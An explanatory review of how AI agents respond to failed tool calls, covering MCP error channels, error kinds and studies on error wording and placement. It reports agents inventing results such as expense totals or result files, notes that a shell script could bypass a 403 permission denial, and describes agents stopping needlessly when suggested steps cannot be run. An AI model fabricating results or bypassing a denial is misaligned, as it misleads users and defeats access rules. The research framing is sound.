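# Tool error messages and fallback behaviour in AI agents

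## What happens when an agent's tool call fails?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. A tool is software the model can use, for example to look up the weather, edit a file or issue a refund. Tools fail often, and for ordinary reasons: a server is down, a login has expired, a file has moved, or the agent has left out a required field. The model can't observe these problems directly. It usually learns of the failure from a line or two of text returned in place of the answer, and it has to choose its next action based on that text. It may try the same call again, look for another route to the same goal (a fallback), give up and tell the user, or make up the answer.

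### One failed call, step by step

A language model only takes in and produces text. A separate program, the harness, sends the model its instructions, runs the tools and determines what text the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this procedure for Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and other agents work in much the same way.

In a hypothetical task, a user asks an agent how much the Lisbon office spent on travel in March and wants the total on the finance ticket. The agent can use `get_expenses` to get an office's expense records for a month, `search_documents` to search the company's files, and `post_comment` to write on a ticket. It also has a shell, a general tool that runs operating-system commands. Codex has a shell by default, alongside any tools the user has connected.

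The harness first builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools with the inputs each accepts, and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request containing the tool name `get_expenses`, the arguments "Lisbon" and "March", and an identifier for the call. The harness then runs the call. Suppose the expense service is overloaded and returns HTTP status 503, the standard code for a temporarily unavailable service.

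The harness then has to turn the failure into something the model can read, and developers have considerable freedom in how to do this. OpenAI's guide to tool use, *Function calling*, lets developers choose the format of the returned string, including any error codes. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a similar text field and an optional flag, `is_error`, which the developer sets to true when the tool has failed. In its example, a weather service is unavailable, and the text gives the error type, a short explanation and the code HTTP 500. If a less careful developer returned only "Operation failed", the model would have no information about the cause.

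The agent adds the error text to the conversation as the tool result, under the same identifier as the call. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the model reads the user's request, its own call and the failure in that order, then chooses what to do next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) calls the first request that contains the failed result the decision step.

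If the model emits another call, the loop repeats, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn. If the model writes a message to the user instead, the turn ends even if the task isn't done, so an apology for not finding the Lisbon total ends the loop just as giving the total would.

Some failures never reach the model because ordinary software handles them first. For example, Amazon's software kit for its cloud services can automatically retry certain 503 responses, pausing between attempts, as http.dev's *503 Service Unavailable* notes. Harnesses can also add to what the model reads after a failure. Woo and colleagues mention a plugin for Google's agent kit that retries a failed tool up to three times with guidance for the model, and a hook in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that adds context after a failed call.

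### MCP and its two error channels

The person who wrote a tool's error text has often never seen the agent that receives it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that lets a server offer tools to agents built by other people. A company can write one MCP server for its expense system, and any agent that supports the standard can use the system. In July 2026, the MCP project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The current version of the specification is dated 2026-07-28 and was released that month. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

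The client is the part of the harness that deals with MCP servers. It requests a list of tools from each server and receives each tool's name, description and schema, a machine-readable account of the inputs the tool accepts. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the call to the server and waits for the reply. Replies follow a general format called JSON-RPC and contain either a result or an error. A failed call can be reported in either field, and which field is used largely determines whether news of the failure reaches the model.

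Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on the subject, reserves the error slot for protocol errors. These include general server errors and faults in the request itself, such as a malformed message or a tool name that does not exist. A failure inside the tool is a tool execution error. For example, the service behind the tool may be down, a date may be in the wrong format, or a business rule may forbid the operation. This kind of error goes in the result slot as text, with a field named `isError` set to true. Here are two failures of the Lisbon task in this format, with some fields left out. In the first, the model has misspelt the tool's name. In the second, the expense service is down.

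```json
{ "id": 7,
  "error": { "code": -32602, "message": "Unknown tool: get_expense" } }

{ "id": 8,
  "result": { "isError": true,
              "content": [ { "type": "text",
                             "text": "Expense service unavailable (HTTP 503)" } ] } }
```

The second reply is a success under JSON-RPC because the server received the request and answered it. The reply's content describes the failure.

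Under the specification, clients SHOULD pass tool execution errors to the model, which is a strong recommendation. They MAY also pass on protocol errors, which is only a permission, and the specification rates recovery from those as less likely. So the model normally sees the second reply above but not the first. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, part of the documentation for the project's TypeScript SDK, describes a protocol error as one the model never sees. That is a fair guide to common practice, although clients may forward protocol errors.

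Also, when a tool's code throws an exception (a program's usual signal that something has gone wrong), the TypeScript kit catches it and returns the exception's message as the text of a tool execution error. A message that a programmer wrote for a log file can therefore reach a model without anyone having decided to send it.

The choice of error channel affects whether the model can correct a failed call. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted proposal to change the Model Context Protocol, gives the example of a flight-booking tool that requires a future departure date. A schema can check the date's format but not whether it is in the future, so a date with the wrong year passes the schema check and fails the tool's own check. If the server reports this as a protocol error, the client catches it, and the model repeats the mistake because it gets no explanation. The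 proposal describes the code editor Cursor sending a date in 2024 and then repeating the same call three times. The specification previously put "invalid arguments" in one channel and "invalid input data" in the other, a distinction that few server developers could have applied with confidence. The accepted change classifies both as tool execution errors.

A call can also return unfinished without having failed. The current version lets a server respond that it needs more input, such as the user's GitHub name. The client collects the input and resends the original call with it attached.

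### Four kinds of error

Knowing that a call failed does not settle what to do about it. Woo and colleagues, who needed a scoring rule for a study of where errors appear in the conversation, sort failures by the action they call for. Applied to the Lisbon task, the four kinds look like this:

| Kind | Example | Action it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | HTTP 503: the expense service is briefly unavailable | Repeat the same call, if repeating is safe |
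| Fixable | "month must not be empty" | Call again with the field filled in |
| Unrecoverable | HTTP 403: reading Lisbon's expenses requires the finance role | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | "File not found: expenses/lisbon-march.csv" | Depends on the context |

The condition on the first row matters because repeating some calls can do harm. Repeating `get_expenses` is safe because the call only reads. It is idempotent, meaning that making it five times has the same effect as making it once. If `post_comment` times out, however, the comment may already be on the ticket, and a second call could post it twice. Repeating a refund or a bank transfer this way would be expensive.

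An unrecoverable error is one that the agent cannot fix, though the user often can. MDN's *403 Forbidden* gives a typical example, in which a caller with a valid login tries to delete a user account and the server refuses because only administrators may do that. This kind of error is a denial, which reports a rule or a missing permission rather than a malfunction. Whether an error is unrecoverable also depends on the agent's tools. For example, an agent can fix an expired login only if it has a way to sign in, such as a login tool and the credentials to use it.

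No short instruction would be enough for the ambiguous errors. Woo and colleagues include missing files in this category, along with non-zero exit codes, the numbers shell commands return when they do not end normally. The search command `grep`, for example, returns 1 when it finds no match, which may be a failure or exactly what the agent wanted to know.

### What the agent can do next

Suppose the Lisbon call has come back with the missing-file error from the table. The agent has six possible next actions.

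1. It can repeat the call unchanged. This works if some nightly export was still writing the file, and otherwise produces the same error again.
2. It can correct the call, for instance by giving the month as "2026-03" on the guess that the files follow that pattern.
3. It can switch to another tool. `search_documents` might turn up the finance team's monthly summary, with the travel total in it.
4. It can use the shell or write its own code. It lists the folder, finds the records under the Portuguese name `lisboa-marco.csv`, and writes a short script that adds up the travel rows.
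5. It can stop and report that the March file is not where the tool expects it, and perhaps ask where else to look.
6. It can invent a result, and post "Travel, March: €4,180" on the ticket although no tool has returned any such figure. This is fabrication: asserting a result that the agent never obtained from a tool.

Agents combine different responses to a failed tool call. According to Anthropic, when a call is missing parameters, Claude retries two or three times with corrections and then apologises to the user.

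An agent can fall back on another tool or on the shell, but the shell is a much broader fallback because it gives the agent access to whatever the operating system permits. Moving from an MCP tool to the shell also changes which safeguards apply. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, while MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

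Whether an agent's next action is sensible depends on the error it received. Running a script that reads the expense folder directly is a reasonable response to a missing-file error, but running exactly the same script after the 403 in the table would bypass a rule about who may read Lisbon's expenses.

An honest report is also hard to tell from an invented figure, because either can be a fluent final message that ends the agent's loop. The user has to check the tool results to know which one it is.

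### Why an agent is unlike a program or a developer

In a conventional program, the programmer decides in advance how to handle a failed call. The code might retry up to three times on a 503, waiting two seconds before each attempt, log the error and exit on a 403, and crash on everything else. The wording of the error message hardly matters, because the program branches on the status code. The program responds to the same error in the same way on every run, but it cannot usefully handle an error that the programmer did not foresee.

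Apart from any retries its harness supplies, an agent has no prewritten branches for handling a failed call. The model picks each action from the text, so it can deal with failures that nobody planned for. In an example from the TypeScript documentation, a model requests a note with the id "drafts", which doesn't exist. The error text lists the only id that does, "welcome", and the model calls again with that id. This makes the wording of the message part of the control flow. Two messages with the same status code can lead to different actions, and because models usually sample their output, the same message can lead to different actions on different runs.

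Most web service error messages were written for human developers, who, like agents, read the text and use their judgement. Many MCP servers are thin wrappers around such services. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 116 official servers, 88.6% of which were built wholly or partly on older web interfaces of this kind. The problem, according to the paper, is that these messages rely on a developer's ability to act outside the failed call. A developer who reads "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" can open a terminal and sign in, and one who hits a rate limit (a cap on requests in a given time) can wait a minute and try again.

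A coding agent with a shell can do roughly the same. A chat application whose model has only the connected servers' tools cannot, because it has no terminal in which to run the command and may have no way to wait a minute between calls. The server cannot tailor its message to the caller, because they all send the same request.

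## How does the wording of an error change what the agent does next?

Xu and Wu counted how often MCP servers return error messages that suit only developers, then ran a large experiment on how agents respond to such messages.

### What MCP servers return when a call fails

The count covered the 150 most-starred MCP servers on GitHub that had public source code, used an official MCP software kit and had changed in the past year. OpenAI's Codex agents labelled up to 30 messages per server, 3,001 in all, using a written codebook. Nearly every message gave the cause of the failure, and 949 also included a suggested next step. About half of these steps (477) were right only under conditions that the server cannot observe, such as the caller's tools, login or permissions.

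Access errors were the worst. For credential errors, 62 of the 67 suggested steps were to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page. For rate limits, 20 of the 30 were to wait and retry, such as GitHub's "Wait before retrying", and none of the 30 specified which call to repeat.

Much of this text probably came with the older web services that MCP servers wrap. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025), the survey that Xu and Wu cite, found that 80 of 114 official servers added nothing to the vendor's web interface beyond routine handling of requests and replies. But inheritance can't explain all of it, because the message "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" contains an MCP server's own command. Whoever wrote that message was writing for MCP and still pictured a developer reading it.

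Mastouri and colleagues also found that servers rarely give agents a way to repair a login. On average, a server exposed about 32% of the operations in the vendor's interface but only about 6% of those for authentication. The most common arrangement was an API key, a secret string that a person puts in the configuration beforehand. Similarly, Xu and Wu counted only 12 credential cases, from 5 servers, in which the server offered a tool that could have made the repair. Their experiment on expired credentials reproduces this uncommon situation, in which the server does offer such a tool.

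### One failure, six texts

The experiment used tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use with working simulated services, such as a ticket system and a trading account. For each scenario, the researchers replayed a task with correct calls up to a chosen point, made the next call fail, and saved the state of all the services. They could then return different error texts from the same saved state and see how the agent responded.

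The experiment covered seven types of failure. Four were errors in the agent's own call: a value in the wrong unit or format, a missing field, the wrong tool, and a resource that did not exist. The others were expired credentials, a missing permission and a rate limit. Each type had 24 scenarios, and each scenario had six texts. Running every combination three times on five OpenAI models gave 15,120 trials. The agent could make up to eight more tool calls, and it had no terminal, browser or clock. A trial counted as a recovery if every service ended the turn in the state the correct solution would have produced. All the texts arrived in the ordinary tool result, so the experiment did not test the effect of their position in the conversation, which Woo and colleagues varied.

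Scenario S016 is a case of expired credentials. The agent logged in to a ticket service earlier in the conversation, but the session has since expired, so its call to `create_ticket` fails. To recover, it must call `ticket_login` with the credentials it used before and then repeat the original call. The table gives the six texts for S016, but the recovery figures are averages over the five models and all 24 expired-credential scenarios.

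| Text returned to the agent | Recovery |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% |
| The cause alone: "create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists." | 82% |
| The cause, then "Please re-authorize to continue." | 84% |
| The cause, then "Call ticket_login first." | 84% |
| The cause, then "Call close_ticket first." (wrong, but the agent has this tool) | 81% |
| The cause, then "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" (the agent has no terminal) | 45% |

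Stating the cause of the error raised recovery by 21 points over the bare notice. Also naming the login tool added only two more points, though it saved some calls. Once told that its session had ended, the agent usually found the remaining steps itself. Naming the wrong tool barely reduced recovery, presumably because an agent that is still making calls can correct the mistake.

The terminal command made the agents less likely to fix the problem. With that sentence added, 55% of trials ended without a repair, even though the login tool was in the agent's list throughout. The agents apparently took the command as the way to fix the problem, found they could not run it, and stopped.

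There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the experiment borrowed its wording from real messages, so the command in S016 is for a Reddit server and has nothing to do with the ticket service. Some agents may have stopped because the advice made no sense, and the design can't separate that from the lack of a terminal. Second, stopping is often correct. If the server has no login tool, as with most of the credential messages in the survey, the best an agent without a terminal can do is pass the command on to the user. So the 45% figure measures the harm in cases where the agent could have solved the problem itself, not the harm across all MCP servers.

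### Why "Operation failed." beat the truth on rate limits

When agents hit a rate limit, they recovered in 59% of trials if the error message was only "Operation failed." Recovery fell to 5% when the message gave the true cause, and was 6% when the message also included GitHub's "Wait before retrying."

An agent that knows only that a call failed will often retry, but knowing that it hit a limit gives it a reason to stop. The HTTP standards also treat status 429 (too many requests) as a signal for an ordinary client to stop. The experiment counted stopping as a failure because its simulated limit imposed no waiting period and a repeated call always succeeded at once. A real service might well have refused an immediate second call. The 59% therefore shows that agents retry when they don't know the cause, but it is no reason to hide rate limits from them.

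A second comparison is less open to this objection. When the text named the failed call, as in "Wait a few seconds and call place_order again", recovery rose to 88%. That was 82 points higher (95% interval 75 to 88) than with "Wait before retrying.", although the advice is nearly the same and the agent was no more able to wait. Even a suggested step that named the wrong tool led to 66% recovery, because agents went on to repeat the failed call anyway. Recovery seems to depend on whether the text contains something the agent can do now. The experiment doesn't test whether the second call would have worked against a real limit.

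When a permission was missing, agents never recovered with the bare notice or the cause alone. The recovery rate was 28% with "Please re-authorize to continue." and 53% when the text named the login tool. These results also need careful interpretation, because a fresh login lifted the restriction in these scenarios. In ordinary use it often would not, and an agent that stops when it is refused permission has usually done the right thing.

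### A filter that deletes the suggested step

Agent developers usually can't rewrite the error messages of other people's servers, so Xu and Wu tested filtering the messages before the agent reads them. They gave each error to a small model (GPT-6 Luna) with a short prompt to remove every sentence that tells the caller what to do next and keep every sentence about what went wrong.

They ran the filter on the 96 expired-credential texts that contained a suggested step, and each time it returned exactly the statement of the cause. Deleting the terminal command raised recovery by 37.5 percentage points to 82%, the same rate as with the cause alone. Deleting a correct step changed recovery by less than two points, which was within the noise. Running the filter over all 949 survey messages with a suggested step cost nine US cents.

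The filter worked less well on real messages than on the experimental ones. The step could be separated from the cause in 764 of the real messages. The filter removed the step from 752 of these, but left the rest of the message unchanged in only 548.

The larger problem is that the filter removes good advice along with bad. This was harmless for expired credentials, because the stated cause already indicates the repair. For a rate limit, deleting the instruction to call again would leave the agent with text that produced 5% recovery, compared with 88% when the instruction was included. For a missing permission, recovery would fall from 53% to zero. These are predictions from the unfiltered trials, since Xu and Wu tested the filter only on expired credentials, but they recommend it only for credential errors.

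Even there, the filter would not suit every agent. A coding agent with a shell might have been able to run the deleted command, and a chat assistant whose server has no login tool would lose the one sentence worth repeating to the user. The filter makes sense when the agent has a tool for the repair but no terminal, which is a narrower case than the headline figure suggests.

### Do more capable models suffer more?

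The title of Xu and Wu's paper makes the claim that developer-oriented messages hurt the most capable agents most. The evidence for it is the effect of the terminal command on expired credentials:

| Model | Recovery, cause alone | Recovery, with terminal command | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra (largest GPT-6 model) | 75% | 6% | 69 |
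| GPT-6 Luna (smallest GPT-6 model) | 83% | 57% | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra made an average of 0.6 tool calls after the error, so in many trials it made none. In 48 of its 68 trials without a repair, the final message left the repair to the user, for instance by asking them to sign in. The gap between its loss and GPT-5.5's was 51 points, with an interval of 29 to 72, which is too large to attribute to chance.

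Xu and Wu call the behaviour literal compliance. On their account, an earlier model tends to read past a suggested step and infer what the task needs, while a newer one treats the step as the instruction to follow and hands the work back when it can't. They cite OpenAI's own guidance for developers, according to which GPT-6 Astra can take old boundaries too seriously and may return for review while there is still work to do. (The same obedience would be useful to an attacker who managed to write the suggested step.)

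The explanation is plausible, but the general claim depends heavily on one model, GPT-6 Astra. Without it, the losses range from 18 to 39 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol are nearly level. The models also differ in generation as well as size, so the data can't show whether capability or some change in training is responsible. The ordering disappears on rate limits, where all five models did badly with "Wait before retrying." and GPT-6 Astra, at 11%, did slightly better than the others. All five models came from one developer. Xu and Wu quote guidance from Anthropic that suggests the same pattern for Claude Fable 5, but they did not test it.

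*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), an independent study, gives a more mixed picture. Agents had to read files, create an issue and write a report in a private installation of GitLab, a code management platform, while the test software injected faults. An agent that tried to finish before completing every required step could receive one of two messages. The neutral message offered another turn and let the agent keep or revise its answer. The guided message listed the unfinished steps, gave advice about retrying, and ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

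GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, had the largest drop in the main comparison, from a 65.7% success rate with the neutral message to 57.4% with the guided one. In 20 matched pairs of runs, the agent succeeded with the neutral message and failed with the guided one, and all 20 involved a rate limit of one or five seconds. In each failure, the agent still had six tools available but called none of them and reported that the work was incomplete. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, both more capable, showed no clear effect.

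In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, scored 7.9 points lower with the guided message, and the entire loss occurred during bursts of server errors. A later version of the advice had no measurable effect on either GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, because both already completed the cases in which recovery was possible.

Gupta's messages are feedback on an attempt to finish, so they are not quite the same as error text. Some part of the guided message other than its last sentence could have caused the early stopping, and the tasks were few and closely related. Still, the pattern in GPT-4o mini looks a lot like literal compliance, in which an agent that can still act stops because a sentence permits it to. If so, the problem is not limited to capable models, and a model's capability ranking is a poor guide to how it will react to a particular message.

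### When more detail helps

In Xu and Wu's experiment, the wording of the error hardly mattered when the agent's own call was at fault. The recovery rate with every message was within four percentage points of the rate with "Operation failed." When a resource was missing, the agent recovered at least 97% of the time, whichever message it received.

This is because the agent could see the mistake without help. In one scenario it had passed "40 gallons" to `fillFuelTank`, which accepts only a number, and that call was still in the conversation. Other faults can't be seen by looking at the call. For example, a model that hasn't worked out what year it is won't see anything wrong with a flight date in 2024. The finding therefore covers obvious mistakes by strong models, and doesn't mean that validation errors need no explanation.

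Across the other studies of error content, detail tends to help when it gives the agent a fact it needs, lacks and can act on. The clearest demonstration is *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026), in which two small models played 50 short text adventures. For each game, the model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a checker returned feedback if a command was not allowed. In one game the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed.

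The researchers compared four kinds of feedback, with at most four attempts per game:

| Feedback after a rejected plan | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw message that a command is not allowed | 28% | 16% |
| Its location and the rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus commands that are allowed, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, plus commands that are allowed, as labelled data fields | 72% | 58% |

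Giving only the location of the error helped little, since the raw message already included the number of the bad command. Nearly all the gain came from listing the allowed commands, and prose worked about as well as labelled fields. With the raw message alone, raising the limit from four attempts to eight produced no additional wins on a subset of 15 games.

These games favour such a list because they needed only two steps, and a list of up to 12 legal commands will often include the winning one, as it did in the game with the spork. A tool that accepts any future date can't list all its valid inputs, but many tools can list the valid identifiers, fields or categories, which a model would otherwise have to guess.

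*Outcome Monitors* (2026) used a detector to spot failures that a tool did not report, then added a notice to the tool result with a list of possible recovery actions. Across four models, completed tasks rose from 35 to 90 out of 320. In about half of cases, the agent switched to a substitute listed in the notice. Because the notice also revealed the failure, the gain cannot be attributed to the list alone.

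For compiler errors, the useful fact may be where a mistake began. Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, worked with Shplait, a teaching language that checks before running a program that its values are of compatible types. They took ten correct programs and made six broken versions of each, every one with a single type error. One of these used a function that adds an item to a list where the program needed the function that joins two lists. A coding agent then tried to repair each program with one of four levels of information:

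- The lowest level omitted type checking altogether and gave only the results of failed tests.
- A minimal message gave the two types in conflict, such as "Int vs. Listof(Int)", usually with no location.
- A conventional message added the place where the checker had noticed the conflict.
- The fullest message added the whole chain of expressions that had led the checker to that point.

Across 2,400 trials with Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, more detailed messages led to more repairs, and type errors were more useful than failed tests. The detail may have helped because the full chain was more likely than the conventional message to include the real source of the mistake. In 21 of the 60 broken programs, the conventional message pointed to the wrong line, in one case 44 lines away from the mistake. Human programmers tend to skim or give up on long messages, so compiler authors keep them short. Krishnamurthi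 and Flatt suggest that compilers could offer a terse mode for people and a detailed one for AI, though they describe their results as preliminary.

By contrast, *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from improving the raw error message. The system it studied translates questions into Cypher, the query language of the Neo4j graph database. When a query failed a check, the system could either pass Neo4j's error message back to the model or first have a model write a tailored hint based on the database's schema, its list of valid labels and properties. In one case, the model had used `YEAR()`, a function Cypher lacks, and the hint supplied the Cypher equivalent.

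Across 1,917 failed queries and six models, the tailored hints led to an exactly correct result 20.9% of the time and the raw errors 19.9%. The raw errors did slightly better when the researchers excluded questions whose correct answer was an empty result, which their main metric scored too generously. They conclude that such a system helps by detecting the failure and sending the query back for another try, and that the extra model call to write a hint is mostly wasted.

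This need not contradict the text-adventure result, because the two studies gave the model different amounts of new information. In the Cypher system, the model that corrected the query already had the schema in its prompt under both conditions, so a hint derived from the schema added little that it couldn't look up there. In the games, the list of legal commands was new. Prokopiou and colleagues did not test retries without error text, so their study does not show how much the raw error itself contributed. The models were also mostly from 2024, such as GPT-4o.

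Raw database errors can be inadequate when one fault hides another. *Post-SQLFix* (2026) gives the example of an SQL query that uses the reserved word `order` as a table name and also refers to a table it never loads. The database reports the second fault only after the first is fixed. The model needed three rounds and 4,217 tokens to repair the query using raw errors, partly because each correction brought back the other mistake. It needed one round and 799 tokens when given a diagnosis that separated the two faults. This single example was chosen to show the benefits of a repair tool, so it establishes only that the problem can occur.

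Suggested steps are also more valuable to an agent that can carry them out and check the result. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) found that deleting suggested fixes from a bug report significantly lowered the agent's success, and that deleting clues to the bug's location as well lowered it most. The shorter reports didn't save money, because agents took more steps before attempting a fix.

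Bad suggestions seem to do less lasting harm in that setting, too. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) gave repair agents hints from three automated tools about where a bug was. When the hints were misleading, GPT-5.6 Luna followed them in 66% to 99% of cases, depending on the tool, but recovered in more than 80% of those cases. A coding agent can open the file, see that nothing is wrong there and look elsewhere, while an agent that receives a command it has no terminal to run gets no such evidence that the suggestion is wrong.

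An explicit message may still fail with a weaker model. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026) tested the agent in LibreDB Studio, a database client they contribute to, with 39 open-weight models and one commercial model. To recommend a change, a model had to supply an SQL statement, a rationale and a list of evidence. One model supplied all three but put the statement in the wrong field, called the rationale `reason`, and gave its single piece of evidence without making it a list. The server replied that three fields were missing. This was true of the field names, but the model had just sent all three values, so the message probably didn't make the mistake clear. The model made the same kind of call four times.

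Some of the server's error messages were counterproductive. One was an instruction to remove the `presentation` field from a report, although a neighbouring tool required that field and the run failed without it.

Bozoğlan and colleagues made five changes to the server, mostly to what it accepted. For example, if a call lacked exactly one expected field and had exactly one unexpected field, the server now treated the field as misnamed and corrected it. A server that can infer the intended call in this way doesn't need to return an error. When six models were re-tested, each completed between 6 and 21 more runs out of about 30. Part of that improvement may be spurious, because the researchers chose these models for their low scores, and some earlier scores combined runs from different days and settings.

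## Does it matter where the error appears in the conversation?

An agent's conversation is a list of messages, each with a role, such as "user" for a person's request or "tool" for a tool's result. Xu and Wu varied the wording of an error, while Woo and colleagues kept the wording as constant as they could and varied where the error appeared, whether the failed call stayed in view, and whether a new user message followed. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and fixed their hypotheses before collecting the data.

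### One failure in five forms

Suppose the Lisbon call has failed with "Expense service unavailable (HTTP 503)". The study's software can add two things to that text. One is guidance, a short instruction that depends on the kind of error. For a transient error it reads "This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." The other is a note restating the failure, in this case "Note from the tool runtime: the last attempt called get_expenses with office=Lisbon, month=March and it failed with: Expense service unavailable (HTTP 503)". The five forms are:

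| Form | What the model reads, in order |
|---|---|
| C0 | The user's request; the failed call; the tool result with the plain error |
| C1 | The user's request; the failed call; the tool result with the guidance at its end |
| C2 | The user's request with the note and guidance at its end (no failed call, no tool result) |
| C3 | The user's request; the failed call; the tool result with the plain error; a new user message with the note and guidance |
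| C4 | The user's request; a new user message with the note and guidance (no failed call, no tool result) |

C0 is what an agent normally receives, and C1 adds only guidance to it. C3 and C4 differ only in whether the failed exchange (the call and its result) stays in the conversation. C2 and C4 differ only in whether the note gets its own user message. Comparing C1 with C3 doesn't isolate a single change, because C3 moves the guidance and also restates the failure. The software, not a person, writes the extra user message and inserts it for a single decision. The next request contains the failure in its original form again.

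The guidance for fixable and unrecoverable errors also includes the correct action for each. A high score therefore means that the model followed the guidance, not that it could diagnose the error without help.

### Most models gave up after a temporary failure

The initial study used 60 invented scenarios with six read-only tools for looking up things like flights and parcels. It covered C0, C1 and C2, plus a version of C2 with the note but no guidance. The table gives the share of cases in which each model repeated the call after a transient error, which was the correct action.

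| Model | C0 (plain error) | C1 (guidance in tool result) | C2 without guidance | C2 (note with guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 78% | 97% | 100% |
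| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 55% | 92% | 100% |

With the plain error, every model except Llama-3.1-8B usually failed to repeat the call. Guidance in the tool result was enough for Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but did little for Qwen3-8B or Gemma 4. The same guidance in a note attached to the user's request worked for all of them. Task completion also improved, with Qwen3-8B completing none of the transient-error tasks with C0 and 92% with C2.

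All the models except Llama-3.1-8B stopped after every unrecoverable error when they received the plain text. Qwen3-8B also never repeated a call after a transient error, so it probably gives up after most errors rather than judging which ones are unrecoverable. When models received the note without guidance, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after only 30% of unrecoverable errors and Qwen3-8B after 60%. Restating a failure next to the user's request seems to make a model try again, which is right for a transient error such as a 503 but wrong for an unrecoverable one such as a 403. Adding guidance to the note corrected this for both models.

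### The Llama models that would not stop

C2's one serious defect was that it made models less likely to stop after unrecoverable errors. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of these errors with C0 but only 2% with C2, even though C2 included a warning that retrying would not help. Llama-3.1-8B rarely stopped with C0 and never stopped with C2. In 55 of the 60 C2 tasks with unrecoverable errors, it called the same tool until it ran out of turns.

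Stronger wording made no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, which stopped in 0 of 60 cases even when the text included "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 when the failed exchange stayed in the conversation and a new user message followed it. It never stopped with the new message alone (C4), and it stopped in only 10% of cases with the failed exchange alone (C1). A run of the model's own failures had a similar effect to a new message. It stopped in 41 of 60 cases after two failed exchanges and in 58 of 60 after three. Woo and colleagues do not claim to know what inside the model causes this.

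C3 meets both conditions. Under C3, Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B stopped in all of them. These two models account for nearly all of C3's advantage in the follow-up study, which tested all 13 models on new scenarios. C3 beat C2 by 3.9 points among the smaller models and 5.3 points among the larger ones, but without the two Llama models, C3 did slightly worse than C2 in both groups.

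No form was best for every model. Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with C3 than with C2, and Llama-3.1-8B repeated a call after a transient error in 82% of cases with C3, compared with 100% with C2. C3 is the safest default of the five because its losses are small, while C2 fails severely on Llama.

The follow-up study also injected errors into histories from six real sessions of Qwen Code, a coding agent. In both models tested, C3 led to a correct action 34 percentage points more often than C0. Its advantage over C2 is much less certain. One model was correct in 57.8% of cases with C3 and 45.6% with C2, while the other showed no clear difference. This scoring accepted a response if any of its calls was correct. Under a stricter count, the first model's gap shrank to 6.7 points, which could easily be chance.

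### From single decisions to whole tasks

In those experiments the software injected the errors itself, so their types were already known. In practice it has to identify the type from the error text. Woo and colleagues therefore built C3 into an inference engine, the software that runs the model, with fixed rules for recognising and classifying failures. A harness could make the same changes.

On ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects temporary and permanent tool failures, turning this feature on raised the pass rate on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the smaller models' gain came from temporary failures, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. On Loud/Quiet, a set of longer tasks scored by their final state, the feature had no measurable effect (−1.1 and +0.5 points), possibly because one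 better decision is not enough to change the outcome of a long task.

The rules gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and no guidance for 66.3%. The researchers also tested a harness that was given the exact type of every injected fault and put the guidance at the end of the tool result, as in C1. It beat the engine by 16.8 points with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones, even though this had been the weaker placement. Better information about the fault therefore helped more than better placement. The tool's own software could report the type of error and the engine could present it as in C3, but nobody has measured this combination.

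The last test ran Qwen Code on six small repositories. Each task was to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check it. When the service refused access with a 403, the results were:

| Model and setting | Runs reporting the access problem | Requests per run | Runs with an invented result file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, feature off | 67% | 7.7 | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B, feature off | 50% | 3.8 | 50% |
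| Both models, feature on | 100% | 1 | 0% |

When the service failed temporarily, the feature raised Qwen3-32B's pass rate from 50% to 100% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 50% to 33%. Each of these percentages comes from six tasks, so only the result for refused access is at all convincing.

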